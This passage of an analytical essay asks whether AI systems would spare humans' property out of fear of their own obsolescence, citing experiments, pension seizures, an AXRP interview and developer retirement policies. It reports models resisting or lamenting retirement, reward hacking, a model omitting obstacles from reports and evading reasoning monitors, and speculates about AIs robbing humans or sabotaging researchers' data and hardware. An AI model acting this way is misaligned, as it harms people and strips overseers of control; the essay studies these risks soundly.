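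These findings weaken the argument because they suggest that agents support the old as insurance mainly when they have no better option. An AI that could protect itself privately would probably do so, even if all AIs would be better off relying on a shared norm.

### Kindness to strangers of different ages

If people don't protect the old as insurance, something else must explain their generosity in the laboratory. Riedl, Schmeets and Werner (2025), in *Solidarity and Discrimination Within and Between Generations*, measured how much people would give when they had nothing to gain. In late 2018 they asked 745 people in the Netherlands to imagine winning €80 while an anonymous partner won nothing. Each participant chose how much to give a partner from each of three age groups: 16 to 34, 35 to 64, and 65 or over. The organisers then paid out the results for one pair in ten.

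On average, people were willing to transfer €31.17, or about 39 percent of the prize. Only 6.3 percent offered nothing to any age group. Since a transfer took place only when the giver had won and the partner had lost, no giver could expect it back. Only about one in nine of the people invited took part, so the sample may have been kinder than the country as a whole. However, the results held when the researchers adjusted for differences in who responded.

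Many participants gave more to their own age group, which fits poorly with the idea that the young see the old as their future selves. A 20-year-old will very likely live to 70, but that does not seem to be enough to make the young and old feel like one group.

The participants also mostly expected smaller gifts than others actually offered. *Preferences for solidarity and attitudes towards the Dutch pension system*, an earlier report on the same study, found that those who expected more from others when in need also gave more. People may simply assume that others are like them. Their generosity could not have caused others to give them more, so this finding is not evidence of a bargain. Still, as in Li and Lukyanov's model, such pessimism could prevent a protective norm from forming even among agents willing to follow it.

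### Societies that abandoned the frail

Outside the laboratory, societies have treated the old very differently. Many have supported old people until they died. Others, often nomadic or close to starvation, neglected, abandoned or killed those who could no longer keep up. Some of these societies respected old people while they were healthy and could still contribute knowledge or work, and withdrew support only when they became frail.

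The people who abandoned the frail knew that they would become frail themselves if they lived long enough, so expecting to be weak is not enough to produce a norm that protects the weak. The expectation may still have had some effect. Carrying a frail person across difficult country could endanger the whole group, and people who expected to die before old age had less to gain from a protective norm. Under those conditions, even a far-sighted young person might have preferred a custom of abandonment, knowing that it would apply to them in old age.

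A rich society of AIs would be in a different position, because feeding and housing humans could take very little of its resources. The distinction between the healthy old and the frail is a more worrying parallel. A norm that protects only those who can still contribute would not protect humans once their labour is worthless, which is when they need protection.

### Governments that took retirement savings

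Modern states have occasionally taken retirement savings without a revolution. In late 2008, Argentina's government announced that it would take over the country's private pension funds, which held roughly $25 billion, and Congress approved the plan about a month later. In 2010, Hungary's government told about three million people with private pension accounts that they would stop earning a state pension unless they moved their savings to the state. Nearly all of them did, and the state gained assets worth roughly $14 billion, much of which it used to reduce its debt and cover its spending.

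Argentina and Hungary both promised state pensions in return, so neither government simply took the owners' property. But most of the owners were still working, so they now held a promise that later governments would have to keep. Voters in both countries were future pensioners and had good reason to worry about the precedent. Argentina re-elected its president in 2011, and Hungary re-elected its governing party in 2014. Many things affect elections, and voters may have thought the state pension was a fair exchange. But their expectation of growing old was evidently not enough to stop either measure, and neither economy collapsed as Russia's did after 1917.

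For humans living off their property among AIs, this kind of seizure may be a more realistic danger than outright robbery. AIs could take over human assets and promise to look after the owners. That would alarm other AIs less than killing or impoverishing the humans, so it would weaken the norm less. The humans would depend on every later generation of AIs to honour the promise.

### Which human reasons would apply to AIs?

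In a 2026 online exchange about whether AIs would respect human property, one sceptic gave three reasons why young people do not kill the retired and divide up their wealth. The young want to retire one day, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to coordinate against the power that old people have accumulated. The sceptic thought only the third reason might also apply to AIs, and that AIs much smarter than humans would soon overcome the difficulty of coordinating.

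Affection for parents probably explains much of why people protect the old, and the generosity in the experiments suggests that people also care about strangers. Even within families, though, affection does not explain all the help people give. *Is it true love?* used European survey data on parents who give money to their children and children who give time to their parents. The pattern of help did not fit pure altruism and fit exchange better. Exchange would do little to protect humans who have nothing that AIs want. Affection could still protect them, but only if developers build AIs that care about humans, or if AIs pick up the habit of caring from human culture.

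The difficulty of coordinating would protect humans for as long as it lasted. Coordination may be easier for humans than it appears, because a government can act for millions of people, as Argentina's did within weeks. AIs might have governments too, or might reach agreements faster than humans can. But they might still be unable to trust one another to stop at robbing humans. A defender of property rights in the same exchange made this point, replying that others could rob the robbers in the same way. On this view, secure property is stable when nobody can be sure who will hold power next, provided that agents dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The sceptic answered that whether property stays secure then depends entirely on how much AIs dislike risk and how large those gains are. Neither side estimated these quantities, so the disagreement remains open.

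The sceptic dismissed the wish to retire too quickly, because any AI that expects to be surpassed and fears what will follow has a similar reason to want protection. But the experiments tested this motive more directly than any other, and it was weak in humans, who mostly either gave regardless of reward or refused to give. AIs might act on it more consistently than humans, since they could think further ahead and keep better records. That prediction comes from theory, however, and has little support from human behaviour.

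In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said he did not want to rest too much on the comparison with human retirees, because there are "some very human-specific norms about old people". The evidence supports this, since retirees benefit from affection, from votes and from customs that developed among people raised by their elders.

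## Will AI systems become obsolete, and what would they lose?

An AI has reason to insure against obsolescence only if it expects to become obsolete and has something to lose when it does. The condition for sparing the weak represents these two factors as q, the chance that successors will surpass the agent, and b, what the agent keeps if its successors spare it. If either is close to zero, this motive to protect humans disappears.

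### How fast newer models overtake older ones

The best AI model usually keeps its lead for only a few weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models had since taken the lead by the end of June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

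The count somewhat exaggerates the turnover because Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. A model that has just lost first place is also only slightly behind, but the gap soon grows. Epoch scores GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in a family that OpenAI released in March 2026, at 146.5. It scores Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest flagship seven months earlier, at 144.3. The margins of error overlap, but a customer who can get the same work from a much smaller model has little reason to pay for the older one.

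Developers also withdraw old models from service. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and retired it on 30 November 2026, fourteen months later. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is due to be retired in January 2027.

A retired model may still be useful. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Anima Labs, a research group that opposes the practice, claims that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in higher demand than many newer models when Anthropic withdrew it. Retirement shows that a developer prefers to run something else, but the retired model may not be obsolete as the argument defines it.

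Even so, an AI that knew this record would be unwise to assume that nothing will surpass it. It also could not assume that its successors would share its goals, because the next leader often comes from a rival company, as when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4. At this pace, impatience would hardly weaken its motive to protect weaker agents, since an AI that discounts the future by 10 percent a year would still value a unit of benefit fourteen months away at about 0.88 today.

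Developers can slow the turnover of models. The Geek, a Russian technology site, reports that Anthropic has moved the training of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027 over safety concerns. A delay like this affects when an AI will be surpassed more than whether it will be. The greater uncertainty is whether AIs strong enough to expropriate humans will be replaced as quickly as today's models are, or at all.

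### Could progress end?

In the AXRP interview, Filan thought it pretty plausible that AI would keep improving after humans had dropped out of the economy. But he could also imagine designers eventually running out of ways to improve AI per atom of matter. An AI at that limit would not have to fear a more capable successor.

Assadi replied that the limit seems far away. But backward induction works from any distance, so what matters is whether AIs could tell when they would reach the limit. Even if physicists could calculate an absolute limit, it would be much harder to predict how close designers will get to it, or which generation will be the last to make a worthwhile gain.

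Protection could also fail before progress stops. If each generation improves on the last by less and less, a successor will eventually be better than its predecessor but not by enough to rob it safely. The value of q depends on the chance of falling far enough behind to be defenceless, which could become small while AI is still improving.

Assadi also argued that an economy can keep changing after its technology has stopped improving. He said much of the past century's growth came from things like better ways of managing large companies. Filan answered that designers would presumably still arrive at the most efficient AI eventually. Assadi wasn't sure, because what counts as best might change with fashion. He gave the example of Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber bracelets that were a craze when he was twelve. The AIs that are best at making one fashionable product may not be the best at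 making the next.

Fashion does help the argument in one way, because it has no last step and so no generation could know it was the final one. But an AI that goes out of fashion loses income rather than strength. If it is as capable as its rivals, it can defend its savings, learn to make something else, or wait for its speciality to come back. It would need a protective norm only if the loss of income eventually left it too poor to defend itself.

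Assadi's suggestion that AIs might want to retire has a similar weakness. He compared them to company founders who work hard for ten years to enjoy their money afterwards. Filan pointed out that people retire mostly because they get old and tired, and that anyone building an AI to do work would prefer that it not want to stop. Assadi agreed, though he thought an AI that looked forward to retirement might work harder. Even an AI that did retire would be vulnerable only if it also fell behind the ones still working.

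Suppose some AIs do become impossible to surpass, and only the fear of a strike by weaker AIs keeps them from robbing humans. Filan imagined unbeatable AIs doing 60 percent of the work and weaker ones doing the rest. He objected that the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers, which the other forty-nine states could not do if they conquered Alaska. Assadi replied that computers are easier to break than land, so weak AIs that saw an attack coming could destroy themselves and leave nothing to steal. He added that small models may always be best for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strongest AIs would have to rebuild the ones they had killed.

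Filan considered the point about fragile computers an open question. In any case, these are mainly reasons to spare AIs that are still working. The strongest AIs could rob idle humans while reassuring everyone who was still useful. Whether the weaker AIs believed those reassurances would depend on how soon they expected to be idle themselves.

Very fast progress could also end the succession, by putting one system so far ahead that it had no rivals and could decide whether to have successors. Guive Assadi's essay discusses this in terms of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. AIs that improve AI software can set off an explosion of progress if r is above 1, but the improvement fizzles out if r is below 1. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent years. He gives an explosion a much lower chance, because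 the AIs would have to work with a fixed stock of chips and with data they had produced themselves.

Anthropic seems to take the risk seriously. The Geek reports that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research into more powerful models.

### What different AIs would lose

If successors surpass an AI and take everything it has, the size of the loss depends on what the AI wanted.

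An AI that wants to keep running, and to spend its savings on projects of its own, would lose nearly everything. It resembles a human retiree, except that it need not die of old age, so its weak stage could last for as long as someone maintains its computers. b could therefore be very large, but the AI would also have to survive successive generations of stronger systems. If each new generation has a 5 percent chance of robbing it, it will get through about nineteen on average before one does.

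A paperclip maximizer does not value survival for its own sake or care who makes the paperclips, but it could still want property as a means of getting more of them made. Assadi argues that it could work, invest and spend its earnings on paperclips, and that it would compare how many paperclips it could expect from revolution and from taking part in the economy, allowing for risk. It would also want protection later from successors with other goals, which could seize its savings and melt down its paperclips.

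If the successors also wanted paperclips, however, an AI that wanted them would lose nothing by being robbed, since its successors would use its property for the same purpose and probably do it better. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance of this, its stake in the earlier numerical example falls from 20 to 2, and the precedent effect needed to make it spare humans rises from about 0.06 to 0.62. The stake also shrinks if the goal can be completed. An AI that only wanted to eradicate malaria would have no further use for its property once its successors had done so.

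An AI with no goals beyond its current task has nothing that a successor could take, so its b is zero. It probably has no standing wish to rob humans, but if a task seemed to call for robbing them, concern for its own future would not stop it.

Assadi accepts that this kind of reasoning would not persuade some AIs. He doubts that anyone could negotiate with an AI that had the objectives of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. An AI that wants above all to hurt people would not spare them in exchange for any amount of property.

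### Why Assadi wants AIs to own things

Assadi ties the argument to legal rights because lasting goals are not enough if an AI cannot own anything. He writes that an AI without legal standing has "nothing to lose but its chains". Under his proposal, AIs could refuse work and own land, shares or bonds as humans can. Humans could not own the AIs but could own anything else, including the companies that supply them with chips and data.

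He would limit these rights to AIs with stable goals, and he thought Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time of the interview, did not qualify.

How much the AIs own also matters. With δ and q at 0.9, b has to be at least 1.23 times c, even if robbing humans would turn certain safety into certain ruin. AIs that had only just acquired rights could easily fall short of this ratio, because they would own very little while humans still owned nearly everything. Rapid growth in their savings would help, since the wealth that matters is what they expect to hold by the time they are weak. Still, the protection works only if AIs can expect to be rich by the time they are strong enough to rob anyone.

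Assadi expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are so uneven. Early in 2026 he wrote that the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. If such gaps close slowly, AIs will work alongside humans for a long time and could build up savings. But AIs may become strong enough to take human property while they still own little if the gaps close quickly.

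An obvious objection is that nobody would pay to build an AI that keeps its wages. Filan had asked Salib whether a similar proposal was secretly a plan to pause AI development. Assadi's simplest answer to the objection was that developers would build AIs they trusted to hand over the money, and that Anthropic could probably train a version of Claude to do so fairly easily. Filan replied that a developer able to do that could presumably align the AI to do whatever the developer wanted, so property rights would add little to anyone's safety.

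Assadi agreed that the proposal would be pointless if developers could be sure of keeping AIs aligned forever. But he expects the values of AIs to drift, as people and companies copy some kinds of AI more than others. He thinks alignment would protect humans at first, and property rights would gradually take over that role. If alignment turned out to be hard from the start, the rights would discourage companies from building AIs they couldn't align, so he was willing to call the proposal a conditional pause.

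This answer is a problem for obsolescence insurance, because an AI that hands over all its wages saves nothing and so has nothing to insure. If its values later drift and it begins to keep its pay, it may already be powerful but still poor. Humans would be in most danger after AIs stopped wanting to serve them but before AIs had built up much wealth.

Assadi also offered a compromise that would avoid some of this, in which the developer owns a share of the AI's earnings and the AI keeps the rest. Filan found this more believable and mentioned a cut of 10 percent. That might not cover the cost of training. As Assadi understood it, training a model costs about as much as running it over its lifetime. In that case, a developer taking 10 percent would break even only if the AI earned at least ten times its lifetime running cost.

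Filan also suggested that people might want such AIs just because they would be good to trade with, for instance if they invented cancer treatments. Assadi compared them to a brilliant engineer in India whose move to America would benefit many people who never share his wages. But as Filan pointed out, no single company has enough reason to pay for a benefit spread so widely.

### What developers do with retired models

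Today's models have no savings to protect, but Anthropic has begun to make promises to its own. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of later models that it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. It made these commitments partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

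In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a departing model, and the company did both.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* quotes the model as saying that it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers and gave it a newsletter because it had asked for somewhere to share its reflections. The company did not promise to do the same for other models. By December 2026, it was saying only that it hoped to make past models public again at some point.

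In other transcripts, models sound less calm about ending. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay by Starlight (2026) on behalf of Anima Labs, quotes Claude Opus 4: "Not transformed into something else, not continued in a new form. Just done." Starlight reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, and that this has harmed them.

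Anthropic warns that a model's answers may depend on the setting and on whether it trusts the company, so it is hard to know how much these statements reveal. If they reflect what the models want, Opus 4 seems to want to continue, while Opus 3 seems to care more about what its successors are like. An AI that wants to continue would have a reason to insure itself, but one that cares more about its successors would have little reason to unless it expected them to turn out badly. Sonnet 3.6's requests would mostly have helped users and later models. It also made them as it was being retired, whereas obsolescence insurance requires an AI to support the norm while it is still strong.

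Training may weaken the motive further. Anthropic says that part of the remedy for models misbehaving under threat of replacement is to train them to see replacement more positively. This is a sensible precaution with present systems. But an AI that does not mind being replaced has less to lose, and so has less reason to want a norm that would also protect humans.

OpenAI's best-known model retirement, that of GPT-4o, depended on user demand. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a second retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some remaining users tried to build their own copies, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported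 in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

Other developers have promised their models less, at least in public. When Anthropic announced its commitments, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that they went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to a model's weights when it is retired. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, let anyone download the weights of many of their models. Other people hold copies of those models, so they can survive whatever the developer decides.

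GPT-4o and Opus 3 both got better treatment than most outdated models, and both had devoted human users. Their users' affection protected them, but an AI could not rely on such protection if its successors felt no affection for it.

### Do stored weights count as protection?

Storing a model's weights protects it from permanent destruction, which has some value to an AI that wants to exist in the future. That value depends on the chance that someone will run the model again. The weights have very little value to a paperclip maximizer while they are in storage, because a stored model makes no paperclips.

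Critics think much is lost in the meantime. Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that retirement is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Mowshowitz applauded the commitments but also wanted developers to find practical ways to preserve access. Anthropic answers that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. A reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested restarting old models occasionally, which might cost little because most of the expense comes from serving millions of users.

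Anthropic's promise also differs from the insurance that AIs would need. The company will keep a model's weights however the model behaved, so the promise gives the model no reason to treat anyone well. The promise also comes from humans and lasts only as long as the company does, but an AI worried about successors far stronger than humans would want to know what those successors will do with the stored weights.

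*The Obsolescence Cycle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests giving older models the jobs they still do well, partly because AIs might one day treat humans as humans treated obsolete models. In that case, storing obsolete models would set an alarming precedent, because an AI society that copied it could stop every human life and claim to have harmed nobody, as long as it kept the means to restart them.

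If an outdated AI owned property, it could use its savings to pay for its own computers and keep running after everyone had stopped wanting its work, which storage alone would not allow. This would cost its developer and its successors nothing, but the AI would depend on those successors to leave its savings alone.

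## Could an AI guard against its successors without any norm?

An AI that supports a protective norm gives something up now and trusts its successors to protect it later. In one laboratory experiment, players gradually stopped giving to the old once they could save for themselves. An AI might likewise prefer protection it controls. It could upgrade itself, build successors that share its goals, merge with its rivals or build a joint successor with them, or refuse to build successors at all. Any of these could make the AI safer, but would weaken its reason to spare humans.

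### Upgrading itself

An AI that upgraded itself to keep up with newer systems would lower q, the chance that successors surpass it. Even imperfect upgrades could change how it treats the weak. In the earlier numerical example, an AI with a precedent effect of 0.10 valued sparing the weak at 1.62, against a gain of 1 from robbing them. If upgrades halved its q from 0.9 to 0.45, sparing the weak would be worth only 0.81, so it would rob them.

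Assadi anticipated this in the AXRP interview. He asked why upgrades couldn't keep humans useful if they can always keep AIs useful. Filan thought AIs would be easier to improve. Developers can record an AI's training data, look up its training settings and examine all its artificial neurons. They could also design future AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas evolution did not design human brains that way. Assadi suggested that a digital copy of a human brain should have similar advantages. Filan agreed that such a copy would be human, but pointed out that nobody gets to design existing humans from scratch, even after uploading them. Filan called his argument very speculative, because AI developers have so far mostly made their systems bigger and more confusing.

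Assadi later added that he thought AIs would exclude humans from some new form of cooperation only if upgrading humans were impossible or highly inefficient. It wouldn't be enough for AIs to be cheaper to upgrade, though a large difference in cost might be a reason not to employ humans.

This answer works better for trade than for safety. Humans whose upgrades always came a few years late could still make contracts, but they would always be weaker than the AIs and would still need protection. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that augmented humans could compete with superintelligences. It suggests that humanity could instead hold back AI development and work on human augmentation first.

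Upgrading is also risky for the AI. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI that retrains itself faces the same problem as one that builds a separate successor, because the improved version may want something different. Training rewards an AI for what it does, and the AI may learn a goal that only tends to accompany the reward. In one experiment Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect all of them. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though it needed only half.

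Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that has come to value bending metal. Its improved version discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The new version makes more paperclips, but the old one would see it as a failure.

Some upgrades may be safer. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but the copies would be rivals if each wanted to be the one to achieve its goal. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually has to reward an AI for its own actions. The AI could also run on faster hardware. Salib considers this relatively low-risk, though he thinks a large increase in speed might still change the AI's goals. Faster hardware would probably not protect it for long, since its successors could use the same hardware.

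### Building aligned successors

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in a comment on Barnett's post. He guessed that someone would eventually solve the technical problem of alignment. Each generation of AIs would then be aligned with the one before, wanting what its predecessor wants or wanting to serve it. Whoever the new AIs were aligned with would no longer need to fear expropriation. Greenblatt therefore expected the cycle to stop quickly. He thought the last generation with a reason to worry would probably be either humans or the first AIs to acquire substantial power.

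Suppose the first powerful AIs can already build successors they trust, so humans are the last who need to worry about their successors. If those AIs don't care about humans, they have nothing to gain from setting a good precedent, because an aligned successor will look after its predecessor however the predecessor treated humans. In the condition for sparing the weak, p1 and p0 are both 1, so the precedent effect is 0.

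Suppose the first powerful AIs fear the second generation, but the second trusts the third. The second is then a final generation, with no selfish reason to reward good conduct. The first AIs can foresee this, so they have no selfish reason to spare humans either.

The first AIs might still spare humans if they couldn't tell when someone would solve alignment, just as they might if they couldn't tell when AI progress would end. If each generation had a 50 percent chance of being able to align its successors, and found out only once it was strong, the precedent effect could be as high as 0.5, which would make sparing the weak worth 8.1 in the example. But when a generation did solve alignment, on average the second, it could rob the remaining humans without fearing its successors. The uncertainty would protect humans only until then.

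Barnett replied that a perfect solution to alignment, with values that never drift and good conduct in every possible situation, probably exists only in fiction. He expected alignment to remain a matter of degree. He wrote that even his own brain was slightly misaligned with who he had been the day before, and that his values had drifted significantly over longer periods. He thought builders at every level, up to radical superintelligence, would have to choose between doing more alignment work and going ahead with something useful but imperfect.

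Greenblatt agreed that alignment wasn't all or nothing, but he expected progress to follow an S-shaped curve that levels off fairly early. He thought solutions that preserve more than 99 percent of the value at stake were feasible, partly because corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, seems much easier to achieve than an exact match of values. A near match might also be good enough, since he doubted that he would use vast resources much better than other people whose philosophical views he broadly endorsed. His main guess was that the fraction of value lost to misalignment would shrink exponentially with each generation of AIs, though he said this was "by no means obvious."

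### How imperfect would alignment have to be?

Barnett is probably right that alignment will never be perfect, but an AI can lose its reason to spare humans even when alignment is well short of perfect. Suppose successors aligned with an AI will always spare it, while other successors will spare it with probability 0.75 if it spared the weak and 0.25 if it robbed them. With the earlier values of δ = q = 0.9, b = 20 and c = 1, the AI's choice depends on how likely its successors are to be aligned with it.

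| Chance of aligned successors | p1 | p0 | Precedent effect | Value of sparing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 8.10 | Spare |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 4.05 | Spare |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.62 | Spare |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.925 | 0.05 | 0.81 | Rob |
| 99% | 0.9975 | 0.9925 | 0.005 | 0.08 | Rob |

An AI gains more by robbing humans once the chance that its successors will be aligned exceeds about 88 percent. This could be true even of an AI that sees a one in nine chance of unaligned successors and has good reason to fear them.

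The table treats each successor as either aligned or not. If alignment comes in degrees, as Barnett argued, a successor that robs an AI may still use most of the property in ways the AI would approve of. At Greenblatt's figure of 99 percent, the AI would lose only 0.2 of its 20. Sparing humans would be worth at most 0.16, even with a perfect precedent effect. The AI would gain more by sparing humans than by taking their property only if it expected to own more than 123 times what it could take from them.

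Small losses could still add up over many generations. If each generation preserves 99 percent of what the previous one valued, only about 37 percent will remain after a hundred generations. If the loss starts at 1 percent but halves with each generation, about 98 percent will remain however many generations follow. So the disagreement between Barnett and Greenblatt depends largely on whether the loss per generation keeps shrinking.

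Even steady drift would be a weak reason to protect humans. With a discount factor of 0.9 per generation, a unit of benefit a hundred generations away is worth about 0.00003 today. The AI's treatment of humans would also have to influence successors that far in the future.

A bigger gap in Greenblatt's argument is that an AI with a loyal successor could still lose everything to a stronger system from a rival developer. The table's percentages should therefore be read as the chance that the strongest successors are aligned with the AI, or that its own successors can defend it against them.

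### How close are developers to reliable alignment?

Salib thinks AIs would find alignment about as hard as humans do. An AI could copy the objective that its developers trained it on, but its actual goals may differ from that objective and are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Greenblatt suggested a "poor man's alignment" in which an AI makes itself bigger, trains for longer and sees how it feels afterwards. However, the changed AI would be the one reporting how it feels, and, as Salib points out, an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. The original could leave the decision to an unchanged copy, but that copy would again face the problem of judging a more capable system.

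A more hopeful essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, suggests that AIs could start by building successors only slightly more capable than themselves. If humans had found a way to align AIs by then, the AIs could use the same method. They might also do more alignment research in a few months than the whole field has done so far.

Only human developers have much of a record, and it is mixed. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often models exploited flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Cheating on a test is very different from robbing a predecessor, but the wide range suggests that a method that works at one company may not protect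 an AI from another company's models.

Newer models aren't always better aligned, either. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing it was in a test. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

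This comparison does little to support Greenblatt's guess that losses will shrink quickly, but it doesn't refute it. It covers only two models, and the tests don't measure how much of their developer's values the models would preserve if they took over. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reported in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) that OpenAI called measuring alignment "difficult" in December because it can never test all the situations that matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as further protections. An outdated AI would find it much harder to contain successors far stronger than itself.

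AIs already help build their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that threshold as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers the help of a capable mid-career engineer. An assistant working under human direction has limited influence over the next model's goals, but an AI that did most of the work unsupervised might be able to align the next model with itself instead of with humans.

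### Merging with rivals

AIs with different goals might avoid the danger from one another's successors by combining. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could fuse their minds or jointly build one successor that represents a combination of their goals. If they designed it well, this successor would look after all of them however they had treated humans, so the precedent effect would again be close to zero.

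Assadi told Filan that merging "seems stupid" to him. He said machine-learning researchers can average the weights of two models of the same size, but that nobody does this for any purpose. Filan mentioned a paper on merging models, though as far as he knew the method was not widely used. Developers do sometimes average several versions of one model, so Assadi's claim is too strong. But those versions usually share a starting point and a developer, which makes them much easier to combine than rivals with conflicting goals.

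Guive Assadi's essay takes joint successors more seriously and discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in the design that a less sophisticated party might miss. Sharing the weights would not solve this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If Anyone Builds It answers that AIs might redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty. It expects the benefits of reliable trust to be enormous, though the redesign might take a lot of work.

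Neither side has shown whether AIs could do this, but a treaty bot could remove the motive for insurance without being perfectly trustworthy. Suppose its builders think there is a 5 percent chance that it will betray them and leave them at the mercy of successors that judge them by their record. The precedent effect would then be at most 0.05. In the running example, sparing humans would be worth no more than 0.81, so the builders would rob the humans.

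AIs too weak to inspect the treaty bot's design would still want a protective norm, because they could not be sure the bot would look after them. They would have much the same interest as humans in seeing the norm enforced, but would be less able to enforce it than the AIs that had joined the deal.

### Refusing to build successors

An AI that can't align a successor might decide not to build one. Salib's argument for this, first posted in May 2023, depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, building a better AI, and aligning it. Salib expects them to recognise the danger first, since most people can follow the argument for it and GPT-4 could already explain it. Building a better AI takes much more expertise. He thinks alignment is harder still, because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable misaligned AI than a capable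 aligned one.

If AIs gain the abilities in that order, they will be able to improve themselves before they can do it safely, and will choose to wait. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, at least if the decision is up to the AIs. If alignment turned out to be easier than building better AI, the AIs would have no reason to wait, but humans would probably solve alignment soon too.

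*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. That gives an AI a good reason to want an upgrade that preserves its goals, but a much weaker reason to accept one that might change them.

There is no sign of the plateau so far. Salib noted that GPT-4 did not yet seem very good at machine-learning research, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached OpenAI's High threshold. This shows that being able to explain the danger isn't enough to make an AI refuse, but it doesn't refute Salib, whose argument concerns AIs with goals of their own that a successor might threaten.

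Refusal also has to be nearly universal. If each of a hundred AIs independently had a 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would be only about 37 percent. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than humans because they could show one another their code or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. There might also be very few AIs capable of self-improvement at first. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, urges AIs to refuse partly because humans are so bad at coordinating on a halt. But AIs could face the same pressure that drives human developers to continue, since any AI that refused might expect a rival company's AI to go ahead. In one tabletop exercise, misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligences they didn't expect to control, but people played the AIs, so this mainly shows that the strategy occurs to humans.

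A successful refusal would bring q close to 0. If the AIs stopped at a level where they could already overpower humans, they would be the final generation and would not need insurance. If they stopped at roughly human level, humans might be able to defend themselves, but that ability would not depend on the AIs' fear of being surpassed.

Refusing to build successors could even give AIs a reason to attack humans. Humans can build new AIs too, so AIs that wanted to prevent successors would have to stop humans from building them. Salib suggests they might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware. In the AXRP interview, Filan thought that early AIs would want to kill humans mainly because humans might build misaligned rivals or interfere with the AIs' plans. This would raise c, the gain from acting against humans, while q was falling. Assadi answered only that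 property rights would change the calculation. They would if the AIs expected new rivals to respect those rights, but then the AIs would have much less reason to fear successors.

### Which of these protections could humans use?

Humans can still try to build aligned successors through alignment research. If it succeeds, the first powerful AIs will care about humans or serve them, so humans won't need those AIs to fear their own successors. Salib thinks humans would have a "fighting chance" of solving alignment before human-level AIs did, because the problem would be about equally hard for both.

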